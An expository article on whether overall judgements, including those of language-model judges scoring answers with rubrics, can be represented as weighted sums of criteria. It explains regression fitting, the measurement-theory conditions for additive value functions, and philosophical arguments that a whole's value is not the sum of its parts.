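# Overall judgements and weighted criteria: whether a model's verdict can be written as a weighted sum, and how to learn the weights

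## Overall judgements, criteria and weights

An overall verdict, also called a holistic judgement, is the single score or choice that a judge gives to a thing taken as a whole, such as a teacher's mark on an essay, a doctor's rating of how severe a case is, or a reader's preference between two answers. Essays, cases and answers all have many separate merits and faults, which raises the question of whether the verdict can be reproduced by scoring each one, weighting the scores by importance and adding them up. The idea is at least a century old. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces it to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, who wanted to use a formula to work out what was on a corn judge's mind. It matters again now because language models do a great deal of judging, and the people who train and test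 other models on those judgements need a single number.

### The weighted sum

A criterion is a named property on which a judge can score something separately, such as correctness or clarity. (Depending on the field, the word may be attribute, factor, cue or dimension.) A weight is the number that multiplies a criterion's score before the scores go into the total. With k criteria, the weighted sum is

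V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where s₁ is the score on the first criterion, w₁ is its weight, and so on down the list. Many authors require the weights to be non-negative and to add to one, as *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) does for the scoring of language-model answers. The total then stays on the same scale as the scores.

Suppose a judge scores two answers to the same question on three criteria, each out of ten. Answer A gets 9 for correctness, 5 for clarity and 4 for brevity. Answer B gets 6, 9 and 8.

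| Weights (correctness, clarity, brevity) | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 4.5 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 6.8 | 3.0 + 2.7 + 1.6 = 7.3 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 6.3 + 1.0 + 0.4 = 7.7 | 4.2 + 1.8 + 0.8 = 6.8 |

B wins under the weights in the upper row and A wins under those in the lower row, although the answers and all six scores stay the same. Two people can therefore agree on every score and still disagree about which answer is better. A leads by 3 points on correctness and trails by 4 on each of the other criteria, so A wins whenever correctness carries more than 4/7 (about 0.57) of the total weight. When B wins, its clarity and brevity make up for its weaker correctness, which is usually called compensation.

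Weights are hard to compare unless the criteria share a scale. If a judge's brevity scores all fall between 6 and 7 while correctness scores run from 1 to 10, differences in brevity will hardly affect the total, even if both criteria have the same weight. The common remedy is to standardise the scores. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, describe this as subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. "Equal weights" normally means the same weight for every criterion after standardising.

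Equal weights may not give criteria equal influence. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied judges that return a continuous score for each criterion, reflecting how confident the model is that an answer meets it. They measured the gap between the average score of answers that truly meet a criterion and the average score of those that do not. A criterion's influence on the total score is its weight multiplied by this gap. If the gap is 20 points for one criterion and 5 for another, equal weights give the first four times as much influence as the second. Rescaling every criterion to the same gap would even out their influence, but it made the rankings less accurate. With Mistral-7B as judge, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26% on one dataset, partly because dividing by a small gap also magnifies the noise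 in that criterion's scores.

### Rubrics and language-model judges

A language-model judge is a language model used to score or compare answers, often from other models. Developers use such judges where no program can check the result, as with medical advice or a research report. Many give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with weights. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) adopts the distinction in educational testing between holistic rubrics, which lead to one overall score, and analytic rubrics, which have the judge score each criterion independently. Its software sends the judge each criterion in a separate request, so that a good impression on one is less likely to affect the scores on the others.

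The usual score for an analytic rubric is points earned divided by points available:

score = (w₁m₁ + … + wₖmₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here m is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. For example, a medical rubric might give 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for a warning about side effects and 2 for plain language. An answer with the correct dose and plain language but no warning earns 7 points out of 10, or 0.7. Some rubrics also contain penalties, which are criteria with negative weights. In the version that Rao and Callison-Burch use, penalties reduce the points earned but not the points available, and the program sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. A 4-point penalty for an invented citation would lower the same answer's score from 0.7 to 0.3.

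*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the normalised weighted sum as the standard way to turn a rubric into a training signal. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, applies it to pass/fail criteria with weights from its annotators. Fan and colleagues list rubrics whose designers set the weights, as well as methods that learn them from people's preferences, derive them from correlations among the criteria or adjust them during training. Some weights are rough. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model label each criterion, then assigned the numbers by hand: 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for "Pitfall", a mistake to avoid.

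Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. In this setup, nobody writes down how the judge combines the criteria. It is an open question for each judge whether some set of weights would reproduce its marks, and a positive answer could mean several things.

### Three claims about one formula

Someone who says that a verdict "is really a weighted sum" may be making any of these claims:

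1. A weighted sum predicts the verdict.
2. The judge arrives at the verdict by summing.
3. A weighted sum is the right measure of quality.

They need different evidence, and it is easy to establish one and then talk as if the others had come along with it.

A weighted sum can predict every choice a judge makes without describing how she decides. For example, a judge might pick the more correct answer, compare clarity only if the two tie on correctness, and compare brevity only if they also tie on clarity. If all scores are whole numbers from 0 to 9, a weighted sum with weights 100, 10 and 1 matches all her choices, because each total is just the three scores read as a three-digit number. An answer that scores 9, 5 and 4 totals 954, so it beats one that scores 6, 9 and 8, which totals 698.

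The psychologist Paul Hoffman argued in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960) that even perfectly predicting a clinician's judgments would not amount to discovering the mental process behind them. He imagined a judge whose verdicts the formula X + Y predicts with 95% accuracy from two pieces of information, X and Y. For positive values, the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY predicts them equally well, because the expression under the root is (X + Y)². We therefore can't tell from the verdicts whether the judge follows one formula rather than the other.

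Hoffman borrowed his name for such a formula from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so a chemist who determines only their composition will write the same formula for each, but their optical properties reveal different crystal structures. When aragonite slowly turns into calcite, the result is called a paramorph because its structure has changed but its composition has not. A "paramorphic representation" of a judge is a formula that reproduces the judge's verdicts but leaves open how the judge reaches them. Hoffman held that nobody knew how accurately the formula captured that process, so it might happen to be the true one. Dawes later gave the term a stronger meaning, that judges do not compute a weighted average at all.

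The same caution applies to weights estimated for models. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimated them for 21 language-model judges and described them as facts about each judge's behaviour, not its internal computation.

The fact that a formula predicts a judge's verdicts best is only limited evidence that it describes how the judge reaches them. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, splits expected prediction error into the irreducible variation in the outcome, the error from using the wrong form of model, and the error from estimating the model on a limited sample. A simple formula of the wrong form can have so much less estimation error that it predicts better than the correct but more complicated one. So if a plain sum predicts a judge better than a formula with many special cases, the judge may still be using the special cases.

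The claim about quality raises a separate difficulty, because predicting a judge well includes predicting the judge's mistakes and tastes. For example, LMArena is a website where people vote between the answers of two models. Its *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) estimated a weight of 0.2381 for answer length and 0.0290 for markdown headers. Length helps to predict the votes, but LMArena estimated these weights to remove the influence of style from its rankings, on the view that length and formatting are not part of a model's quality.

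A weighted sum can also measure something that the overall verdict misses. Dawes describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and also rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a weighted sum of the same doctors' coded features did. Einhorn could check against survival times. An essay or a chatbot's answer often has no comparable outcome, and then the case for a particular sum has to rest on other people's verdicts or on an argument about what quality is.

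### Fitting the weights

Researchers fit the weights with a statistical procedure called regression, using a set of items that each have criterion scores and an overall verdict. If the verdicts are numbers, linear regression finds the weights and a constant that minimize the sum, over all items, of the squared differences between the formula's totals and the actual verdicts. A fitted weight of 0.5 on correctness means that the predicted verdict rises by half a point when correctness rises by one point and the other scores stay the same.

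Rao and Callison-Burch give an example in which this works almost perfectly. They had 1,240 student answers to chemistry questions, each with a yes or no on every criterion and a total from a teaching assistant, but not the points each criterion was worth. Regression recovered weights close to whole numbers, as one would expect if the assistants were adding up points from a marking scheme.

Most judges have no marking scheme, and their fitted weights are harder to interpret because criteria can be correlated. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) In an example that Hoffman took from a statistics textbook, one criterion has a correlation of 0.4 with the verdict, a second has a correlation of 0 with it, and the two criteria have a correlation of 0.707 with each other. Regression gives them weights of 0.8 and −0.566. The second criterion gets a large negative weight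 because it helps to cancel variation in the first that is unrelated to the verdict. Hoffman pointed out that the second criterion would get this weight even if the judge had never seen it.

When the verdict is a choice between two answers, the tool is logistic regression. The researcher subtracts B's score from A's on each criterion, takes the weighted sum of the differences, and converts the result z into a probability that the judge picks A:

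P(A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The formula gives 0.5 when z is zero, close to 1 when z is large and positive, and close to 0 when z is large and negative. With the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, answer A's lead is 7.7 − 6.8 = 0.9, which gives A a 71% chance of being chosen. Tripling all three weights keeps their proportions the same but raises the chance to 94%. The overall size of logistic weights therefore reflects how reliably the judge follows the sum, and only their proportions can be compared with weights that add to one. Fitting means choosing the weights that make the judge's actual choices most probable.

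Cao and colleagues fitted formulas of this kind to a judge's own choices, which gives weights that describe that judge. They also fitted weights to reference labels, the human or benchmark verdicts that a judge is supposed to match, and those weights describe the reference standard instead.

### Explained variance and held-out accuracy

For numerical verdicts, the usual measure of success is explained variance, written R². It compares the formula with the laziest possible prediction, which is to guess the average verdict every time:

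R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the formula) / (sum of squared errors of the average)

Suppose a judge's verdicts on four answers are 4, 6, 7 and 9, and a formula predicts 5, 6, 7 and 8. The formula's squared errors add up to 2. Guessing the average verdict, 6.5, for every answer would give a total of 13. R² is therefore 1 − 2/13, or about 0.85, which means the formula accounts for about 85% of the variation in the verdicts.

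That figure is too high when it comes from the same verdicts that the researcher used to fit the weights. Regression overfits, meaning that it fits the weights partly to chance patterns in the sample, and having more criteria makes this worse. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) give an example with 50 observations and 20 weak predictors, where the average R² is 0.45 in the sample and 0.02 on new data. With 200 observations and 5 stronger predictors, the figures are 0.32 and 0.30.

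Fitting the weights on some of the verdicts and testing the formula only on the rest protects against overfitting. For choices between two answers, the test measures held-out accuracy, the share of the held-out choices that the formula predicts correctly. Cao and colleagues fitted weights for 87 criteria on three quarters of the pairs from each source and tested on the remaining quarter.

R² and held-out accuracy measure different things, even when both are calculated on unseen data. An R² of 0.5 means that the formula captures half the variation in the scores, while an accuracy of 50% on a choice between two answers is no better than chance. Neither measure can be inferred from the other. If a formula gave scores of 1, 3, 4 and 6 to the four answers above, every score would be three points too low and R² would be well below zero, but the formula would still pick the judge's favourite from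 every pair.

Both measures also depend on how consistent the judge is. No formula can fully predict the scores of someone who gives the same essay a 6 on Monday and an 8 on Friday, so a low figure can mean that the weighted sum is a poor description or that the judge is inconsistent. Hoffman had his judges score the same profiles again several days later to distinguish between these explanations.

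## When a weighted sum can represent a judgement exactly

A judge's verdicts may not fit any weighted sum, even if she never contradicts herself and always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Around 1960, economists and psychologists worked out which patterns of preference a sum can reproduce. They needed no numerical scores from the judge, only her ranking, meaning which of any two answers she prefers or whether she finds them equally good.

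### Straight lines and curves

The theory covers a more flexible formula than the weighted sum, called the additive value function. With this formula, the judge finds answer x at least as good as answer y exactly when

v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₖ(xₖ) ≥ v₁(y₁) + v₂(y₂) + … + vₖ(yₖ)

Here x₁ is the level of answer x on the first criterion, and v₁ is a function that turns levels on that criterion into value. In a weighted sum of raw scores, each function is a straight line, such as v₁(x₁) = w₁x₁, but in general the functions can be curves.

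Bouyssou and Pirlot (2003), in *Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM*, give the example of a consultant choosing an office. He would accept a commute of 25 minutes instead of 20 if the share of his clients living near the office rose from 70% to 78%. Starting from 78%, he would accept the same five extra minutes for a rise to 88%. The two rises are therefore worth the same to him, but a weight on the raw percentage would make the second worth a quarter more. A sum can still describe him, but only after a curve has converted percentages into value. More generally, a sum of such curves may fit a judge perfectly even when a weighted sum of raw scores fits badly.

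In most rubrics, the judge marks each criterion by itself, say from 1 to 10, and a program adds up the marks, without using trade-offs like the consultant's. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) records an exchange between two decision analysts, Smith and Dyer. Smith asked whether the right pattern of preferences was enough to guarantee a sum. Dyer said it was, but that anyone who scores a criterion without trading it off against another is also assuming something about strength of preference. For a rubric, this means assuming that equal differences in marks stand for equally large improvements, so that going from 4 to 5 on clarity is worth as much as going from 8 to 9. A judge's ranking might fit some additive value function even though her marks are the wrong numbers to put into it.

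### Preferential independence

If two answers are equally clear, clarity adds the same amount to both weighted sums, so their shared level of clarity can't affect which answer the judge prefers. The same goes for any group of criteria on which two answers match.

A group of criteria is preferentially independent of the rest if the judge's preference between two answers that differ only on that group does not depend on the levels they share on the other criteria. The criteria are mutually preferentially independent if this is true of every possible group. Decision analysts know the term from the textbook whose manuscript is Raiffa and Keeney's *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (1975). An additive value function can represent the judge's preferences only if the criteria are mutually preferentially independent.

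Suppose a judge prefers detail in accurate answers and brevity in inaccurate ones, perhaps because a short wrong answer wastes less of the reader's time. A sum would have to satisfy both of these:

v(accurate) + v(detailed) > v(accurate) + v(brief)

v(inaccurate) + v(brief) > v(inaccurate) + v(detailed)

After the shared terms cancel, the upper line requires detail to be worth more than brevity and the lower line requires it to be worth less, so no weights or curves can satisfy both.

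Such preferences are common. Bouyssou and Pirlot mention diners who want red wine with beef and white wine with fish, and people who prefer pizza to steak but don't want pizza two days in a row. They report that many authors attribute these cases to badly chosen criteria. One could, for example, replace length with "suitable length", which is high for a detailed accurate answer and for a brief inaccurate one. A sum would then work, but whoever scores suitable length has to consider accuracy too, so the interaction is still present in the scoring.

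Checking the criteria one at a time isn't enough. Suppose a judge ranks answers by correctness × clarity + brevity, with all scores positive. Improving any single criterion always helps, so each criterion passes the test. But suppose one answer has clarity 3 and brevity 1, and another has clarity 1 and brevity 4. If both have correctness 1, their totals are 4 and 5, and the judge prefers the briefer one. If both have correctness 3, the totals are 10 and 7, and she prefers the clearer one. Her trade-off between clarity and brevity depends on correctness, so no additive value function can represent her ranking.

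### Interactions that disappear on another scale

Some interactions depend only on how the judge writes down her verdicts. Suppose that correctness and clarity can each be low or high, and the judge gives these overall values:

| | Low clarity | High clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Low correctness | 1 | 2 |
| High correctness | 2 | 4 |

Taking logarithms can remove an apparent interaction between criteria. Here, better clarity adds 1 point when correctness is low and 2 points when it is high. If we take logarithms to base 2, the values of the four answers change from 1, 2, 2 and 4 to 0, 1, 1 and 2. Each improvement now adds exactly 1, and the order of the answers stays the same. This works because the original values fit a judge who multiplies, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Exponentiating turns addition back into multiplication and also preserves the order, so we can never tell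 from a ranking alone whether a judge adds or multiplies.

Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, discuss a less obvious case, in which the value of two things together is

U(x and y) = U(x) + U(y) − δU(x)U(y)

where δ is a constant. The product term looks like a real interaction. However, 1 − δU(x and y) equals (1 − δU(x)) × (1 − δU(y)), so a logarithm again produces a plain sum. With δ = 1, this is the rule for the probability that at least one of two independent events happens. Two events with probability 0.5 each give 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. On the scale −ln(1 − U), each event has the value 0.69 and the two together have the value 1.39, which is their sum apart from rounding.

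The judge prefers detail in accurate answers and brevity in inaccurate ones, and no rescaling that preserves the judge's ranking can remove this reversal, because the preferred answers always stay above the others. Psychologists often plot verdicts against one criterion, with a separate curve for each level of another. A reversal makes the curves cross, whereas curves that spread apart without crossing may become parallel on a different scale.

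Whether we may take logarithms depends on what the overall values mean. If they only rank answers, we can use any rescaling that keeps their order. If someone will average them, the scale matters. Two answers worth 1 and 4 have a higher average than two answers worth 2 each (2.5 against 2), but after taking base-2 logarithms both pairs average 1. Bouyssou and Pirlot make the same reservation for values that must reflect differences in preference or be used to calculate expected values. If a judge gives the values 1, 2, 2 and 4 and means the gaps literally, the interaction between the criteria matters, and we can't use logarithms to remove it.

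Explained variance is a poor guide to whether an interaction is removable. For the values 1, 2, 2 and 4, the best weighted sum has an R² of about 0.95, although a sum can reproduce their ranking exactly. The judge who likes detail only in accurate answers might give 4 to accurate and detailed, 3 to accurate and brief, 2 to inaccurate and brief, and 1 to inaccurate and detailed. No weighted sum can reproduce that ranking, yet the best one still has an R² of 0.80. Its weight for length is zero, even though length affects all her verdicts.

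### The theorem for three or more criteria

Independence is necessary for a sum, and with three or more criteria it comes close to being sufficient. Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, proved this for economists in a paper published the following year. Luce and Tukey reached an independent version for two criteria in 1964, and Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky developed the theory further in *Foundations of Measurement* in 1971. In the form that Bouyssou and Pirlot give, the theorem starts from two assumptions:

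- At least three criteria are essential, meaning that each of them makes a difference to the judge's preference between some answers.
- Restricted solvability holds. If changing one criterion can make an answer better than some target answer and can also make it worse, then some level in between makes the two exactly equal in the judge's eyes.

Given these assumptions, an additive value function exists if and only if three conditions hold:

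- The judge can compare any two answers, and her preferences are transitive. If she finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then she finds x at least as good as z.
- The criteria are mutually preferentially independent.
- The preferences are Archimedean, which means that enough equal steps on a criterion, however small, will eventually cover any gap on it.

The example of the consultant's office shows how the proof works. Five minutes of commuting served as the unit of value, and his answers marked off steps of equal value in client access at 70%, 78% and 88%. Further questions would extend this scale, and a step in client access could then be used to mark off the commute in the same way. Smaller units give a finer scale. Solvability guarantees that the necessary ties exist, and the Archimedean condition guarantees that any level can be reached in a finite number of steps.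 Luce and Suppes suggest that this theory did more than any other to persuade psychologists that they could measure things without the usual method of physics, which builds up a length by laying rods end to end.

The technical assumptions matter for the judge who compares clarity only when two answers tie on correctness. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 reproduced her choices when the scores were whole numbers from 0 to 9. If correctness can take any value between 0 and 1, no sum can reproduce them. Every increase in correctness, however small, would have to add more value than the whole range of clarity, and infinitely many increases fit between 0 and 1. Her preferences are transitive and independent, but she never finds two different answers equally good, so solvability fails.

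Debreu's version replaces solvability and the Archimedean condition with continuity. Roughly, this means the scales have no gaps, and a small enough change in an answer never makes the judge's preference jump. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, completed the argument that the solvability version is more general. It covers everything that Debreu's does, as well as some scales made of separate, evenly spaced points.

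### The extra condition for two criteria

With only two criteria, independence means merely that the judge ranks levels of clarity in the same order whatever the correctness, and levels of correctness in the same order whatever the clarity. That isn't enough for a sum, as an example from Bouyssou and Pirlot proves. If we call their two criteria correctness and clarity, the judge ranks the nine possible answers like this, with 1 as the best:

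| | High clarity | Medium clarity | Low clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High correctness | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Medium correctness | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Low correctness | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The answers get worse along every row and down every column, so independence holds. But the judge puts medium correctness with high clarity (2) above high correctness with medium clarity (3). She also puts low correctness with medium clarity (7) above medium correctness with low clarity (8). In a sum, these preferences mean

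correctness(medium) + clarity(high) > correctness(high) + clarity(medium)

correctness(low) + clarity(medium) > correctness(medium) + clarity(low)

If we add the two lines, medium correctness and medium clarity appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

correctness(low) + clarity(high) > correctness(high) + clarity(low)

The judge has these the other way round, in sixth and fourth place, so no sum can represent her ranking.

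The rule she breaks is called double cancellation, because two terms cancel. In general, if (b, d) is at least as good as (a, e), and (c, e) is at least as good as (b, f), then (c, d) must be at least as good as (a, f). The Thomsen condition is the same rule restricted to ties. If both criteria are essential and solvability holds, then independence, transitivity, the Archimedean condition and the Thomsen condition guarantee that a sum can represent the judgement.

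We can also see this geometrically by plotting correctness on one axis and clarity on the other, and drawing curves through answers that the judge finds equally good. A sum exists if we can stretch the two axes so that all these curves become parallel straight lines. Debreu based his proof on a result of this kind about three families of parallel lines, which the mathematician G. Thomsen first proved for smooth curves. Luce and Suppes point out that independence only keeps the curves from crossing, and many sets of curves that never cross can't all be straightened at once.

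A third criterion makes the Thomsen condition unnecessary because independence then applies to pairs of criteria as well, and this is a much stronger demand. Write (a, t, p) for an answer's levels of correctness, clarity and brevity, and ~ for a tie. Suppose that (a, t) ~ (b, s) and (b, v) ~ (c, t) whenever brevity is the same. The Thomsen condition requires that (a, v) ~ (c, s). To prove it, find two levels of brevity, p and q, such that clarity t with brevity p ties with clarity s with brevity q. Then

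(a, s, q) ~ (a, t, p) ~ (b, s, p)

The answers at the two ends share clarity s. By independence they still tie if we change that shared level to v, so

(a, v, q) ~ (b, v, p) ~ (c, t, p) ~ (c, s, q)

The answers at the ends now share brevity q, and dropping it gives (a, v) ~ (c, s).

### Scales with only a few levels

That proof needs brevity levels that produce exact ties, which a rubric with pass/fail criteria or marks from 1 to 5 may not have. Gonzales notes that the standard theorems do not apply to such scales. Gonzales also gives an example in which only two criteria are solvable and the Thomsen condition fails even though independence holds.

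Wakker describes a ranking with three criteria, each at level −1, 0 or 1. The judge ranks answers by the first criterion plus the second plus five times the third, with one exception. When two answers match on the third criterion, she prefers (1, 0) on the first two to (0, 1), although their totals are equal. Her preferences are transitive and independent, but no sum fits them, so checking those two properties isn't enough to show that a sum exists. She finds (−1, 0) as good as (0, −1), and (1, −1) as good as (−1, 1). If a sum fitted her preferences, adding these two ties and cancelling would make (1, 0) as good as (0, 1), which contradicts her preference for (1, 0).

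For scales with finitely many levels, the full set of conditions extends double cancellation to longer and longer chains of comparisons. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that no finite list of these conditions is enough for every finite set of answers. But any particular set requires only finitely many, and a computer can check them all at once.

### What a weight means

In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights determines how much gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on the other. If correctness has a weight of 0.6 and brevity 0.4, one more point of correctness makes up for a loss of 1.5 points of brevity. *Common mistakes in making value trade-offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off in these terms, as the gain on one objective that compensates for a lesser achievement on another.

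A criterion's weight depends on the scale used to score it. Suppose correctness and brevity are both scored out of 10, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. An answer that gets 8 for correctness and 5 for brevity then totals 4.8 + 2.0 = 6.8. If the judge now marks correctness out of 100, the same answer gets 80, and the weight of correctness has to fall to 0.06 to keep the total at 6.8. Correctness now has less than a sixth of the weight of brevity, although the judge's preferences haven't changed.

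One way around this is to set each criterion's function to 0 at its worst level and 1 at its best. The weight is then the value of going from worst to best, which has a clear meaning even when the function is a curve. But the weight now depends on which levels we call worst and best. Suppose that improving an answer from 0% to 100% correct is worth 80 units to a judge, at a steady rate, and that cutting it from 1,000 words to 100 is worth 20. The weights are 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for brevity. If all the answers we compare are between 90% and 100% correct, going from worst to best on correctness is worth only 8 units. The cut in length is still worth 20, so the weights become 0.29 for correctness and 0.71 for brevity.

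"Correctness matters most" therefore has no definite meaning until someone gives the ranges. Correctness gets four times as much weight as brevity over one range and less than half as much over the other, even though the judge's preferences are the same. Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a "common but critical mistake" to look for weights by asking which criterion is more important. Standardising the scores doesn't solve the problem, because dividing by the standard deviation ties each weight to how much the answers in a particular sample vary.

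People often overlook a criterion's range when they weight it, although a wider range should mean more weight. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments on this. When participants rated importance directly, their weights did not change with the range. When they made trade-offs or used swing weighting, in which they judged how much an improvement from worst to best was worth, their weights did change, but less than they should have.

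### Testing a judge

To test a particular judge for independence, we can show her two answers that are equally correct but differ in clarity and brevity, and ask which she prefers. We then change the correctness of both by the same amount and ask again. If her preference changes, a sum can't represent her judgements, unless the change was a mistake. With ten criteria, there are 1,022 groups of them to check, although Wakker notes that Gorman showed in 1968 that a weaker version of independence is enough. Each test of double cancellation takes only three comparisons. Psychologists have run tests like these since at least 1959, on preferences and on judgements such as how similar two drawings of faces look.

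A more thorough method is to collect many comparisons and have a computer search for a sum that fits them all, by finding a value for each level on each criterion. If the judge prefers x to y, x must have the higher total, and if she finds them equal, their totals must be equal. Linear programming, a standard technique for solving linear equations and inequalities, then determines whether any values satisfy every comparison. If none do, Bouyssou and Pirlot suggest looking for values that violate as few comparisons as possible, or asking the judge to reconsider some of her comparisons.

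In the ranking of nine answers above, reversing one of the 36 pairwise comparisons is enough to make a weighted sum fit exactly. If the judge swaps the answers in seventh and eighth place, high, medium and low correctness can be worth 5, 3 and 0, and high, medium and low clarity 3.5, 1 and 0. The theorems don't allow for mistakes by the judge, so it makes sense to repeat the comparisons that rule out a sum before concluding that a real judge has no additive value function.

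Some combinations may also be impossible to show the judge. For instance, a ten-word answer can't explain every side effect of a drug. Wakker (1993), in *Additive representations on rank-ordered sets II. The topological approach*, warns that researchers have underestimated the difficulties that missing combinations create for the theorems. The search by linear programming still works, because it uses only the comparisons the judge made.

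Even when a sum fits every comparison, other sums may fit too. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a ranking of six answers on two criteria, one with three levels and the other with two. If the two levels have values 3 and 0.5, the ranking fits whether the three levels have values 3, 1 and 0 or 3, 2 and 0. So we can't tell from the judge's comparisons whether the middle level is a third or two thirds of the way from the worst to the best. On scales rich enough for the theorems to apply, the comparisons fix the rates of exchange, and we can only multiply all the functions by the same positive number or add a constant to any of them.

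## The argument that the value of a whole is not the sum of its parts

Philosophers have approached this question through cases where adding seems to give the wrong answer. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, begins with a person's life. Two lives could contain the same days in opposite orders, so that one gets steadily better and the other steadily worse. On the simplest view, the value of a life is the sum of the values of its days, which makes these two lives equally good. Many people would rather have the life that improves, and if they are right, the value of a life is not just that sum.

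Cases like this bear on whether a sum is the right measure of value, but they don't settle whether a sum might still predict most people's verdicts.

### Moore's organic unities

The best-known argument comes from the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he wrote that the value of a whole "bears no regular proportion" to what we get by adding up the values of its parts. He called a whole organic if its value differs from that sum. His example is the awareness of a beautiful object:

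1. A beautiful object that nobody is aware of has little value, or none.
2. Awareness by itself adds little, because people are aware of plenty of dull things and those experiences may be worth nothing.
3. Awareness of a beautiful object has great value.
4. So the whole is worth far more than the object and the awareness added together.

The conclusion follows only if awareness of a beautiful object is worth the same as awareness of a dull one. Moore believed that it is, because he held that a part has the same intrinsic value, meaning its value in itself and apart from its effects, inside a whole as outside it. On this view, it is a mistake to credit the part with the value of the whole.

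Thomas Hurka sets out Moore's arithmetic in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005). If two parts are worth a and b on their own, and their combination has a further value c, the total is a + b + c. Moore applied this to punishment. He thought that vice and pain are both bad, but that things are better overall when a vicious person suffers for their vice. Suppose the vice is worth −10, the pain −4 and the combination +6. The total is −8, which is better than the −10 for unpunished vice.

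Earlier philosophers such as F. H. Bradley held that the values of the parts merge into the value of the whole, so nobody can calculate one from the other. Moore's version allows the calculation, but only if you already know c, and the obvious way to find c is to judge the whole and subtract a and b.

Moore's example also supports less than his phrase "no regular proportion" suggests. If the value of an experience were the beauty of its object multiplied by the viewer's attention, it wouldn't be a sum, but it would still follow a fixed rule.

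The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm gave a case in which a preference reverses. Suppose that looking at a certain painting is slightly better than listening to a certain piece of music, and that a second painting, exactly like the first, is then added to each option. Most people would prefer the music and a painting to two identical paintings. In a sum, the added painting contributes equally to both options, so the two paintings would still be better. Rescaling the values cannot remove a reversal like this, though it could remove Moore's surplus if the object and the awareness each have a little value on their own.

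### Arguments from paired cases

A good deal of moral argument works by comparing two cases that differ in a single respect. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, called these contrast arguments and charged that they quietly assume value is additive. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, explains the charge with an argument that James Rachels published in 1975. Some people think it is worse for a doctor to kill a patient than to let the patient die, because killing is worse than letting die. Rachels replied with a story about two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One of them does it. The other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by. The argument then runs:

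1. The two cases differ only in that one man kills and the other lets someone die.
2. Neither man has done anything worse than the other.
3. If a difference has no moral weight in one pair of cases, it has none in any pair.
4. So killing a patient is no worse than letting the patient die.

Kagan objects to step 3, which is true if each factor adds a fixed amount to the value of an act, regardless of the other factors. But a factor may matter only in combination with certain others. Perhaps the difference between killing and letting die matters a good deal when a doctor acts from mercy, but not when two men both act from malice. Rachels may still be right about euthanasia, but the case of the drowned cousins doesn't prove it. The objection applies equally to his opponents, who can't conclude from one pair of cases in which killing is clearly worse that it is always worse.

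Brown gives an example with numbers, based on a view that the philosopher Graham Oddie drew from Kant. On this view it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

Someone who looked only at virtuous people would find that happiness adds 2, but it would be wrong to add 2 for everyone, because happiness takes away 2 when the person is vicious. The objection that happiness must make the same difference in both rows assumes that Kant's view is false.

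### Reasons that change direction

Jonathan Dancy made this kind of variation into a general theory of reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes his holism about reasons as the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against the act, in another. Atomism is the opposing view that a reason always counts in the same direction. That a remark would be funny is often a reason to make it, but at a funeral it could be a reason to keep quiet. Tsu's *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness* gives the example of a lie, which is normally objectionable but may be what a bluffing game calls for.

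Holists say that circumstances can enable, intensify or defeat a reason. An appreciative audience enables the humour of a remark to count in its favour. A gloomy mood that badly needs lifting intensifies that reason. If the remark is also offensive, its offensiveness may defeat the reason, so that the humour no longer counts at all.

Defeat is different from being outweighed, though the verdict may be the same. Suppose a funny, offensive remark scores −5 overall. Its humour might be worth 3 and its offence −8, as in an ordinary sum, or its humour might be worth nothing here and its offence −5. To find out which, we can compare the remark with one that is just as offensive but not funny. If the funny one is no better, its humour has been defeated. This is a paired comparison, but a safe one, because we use it only to draw a conclusion about humour in offensive remarks.

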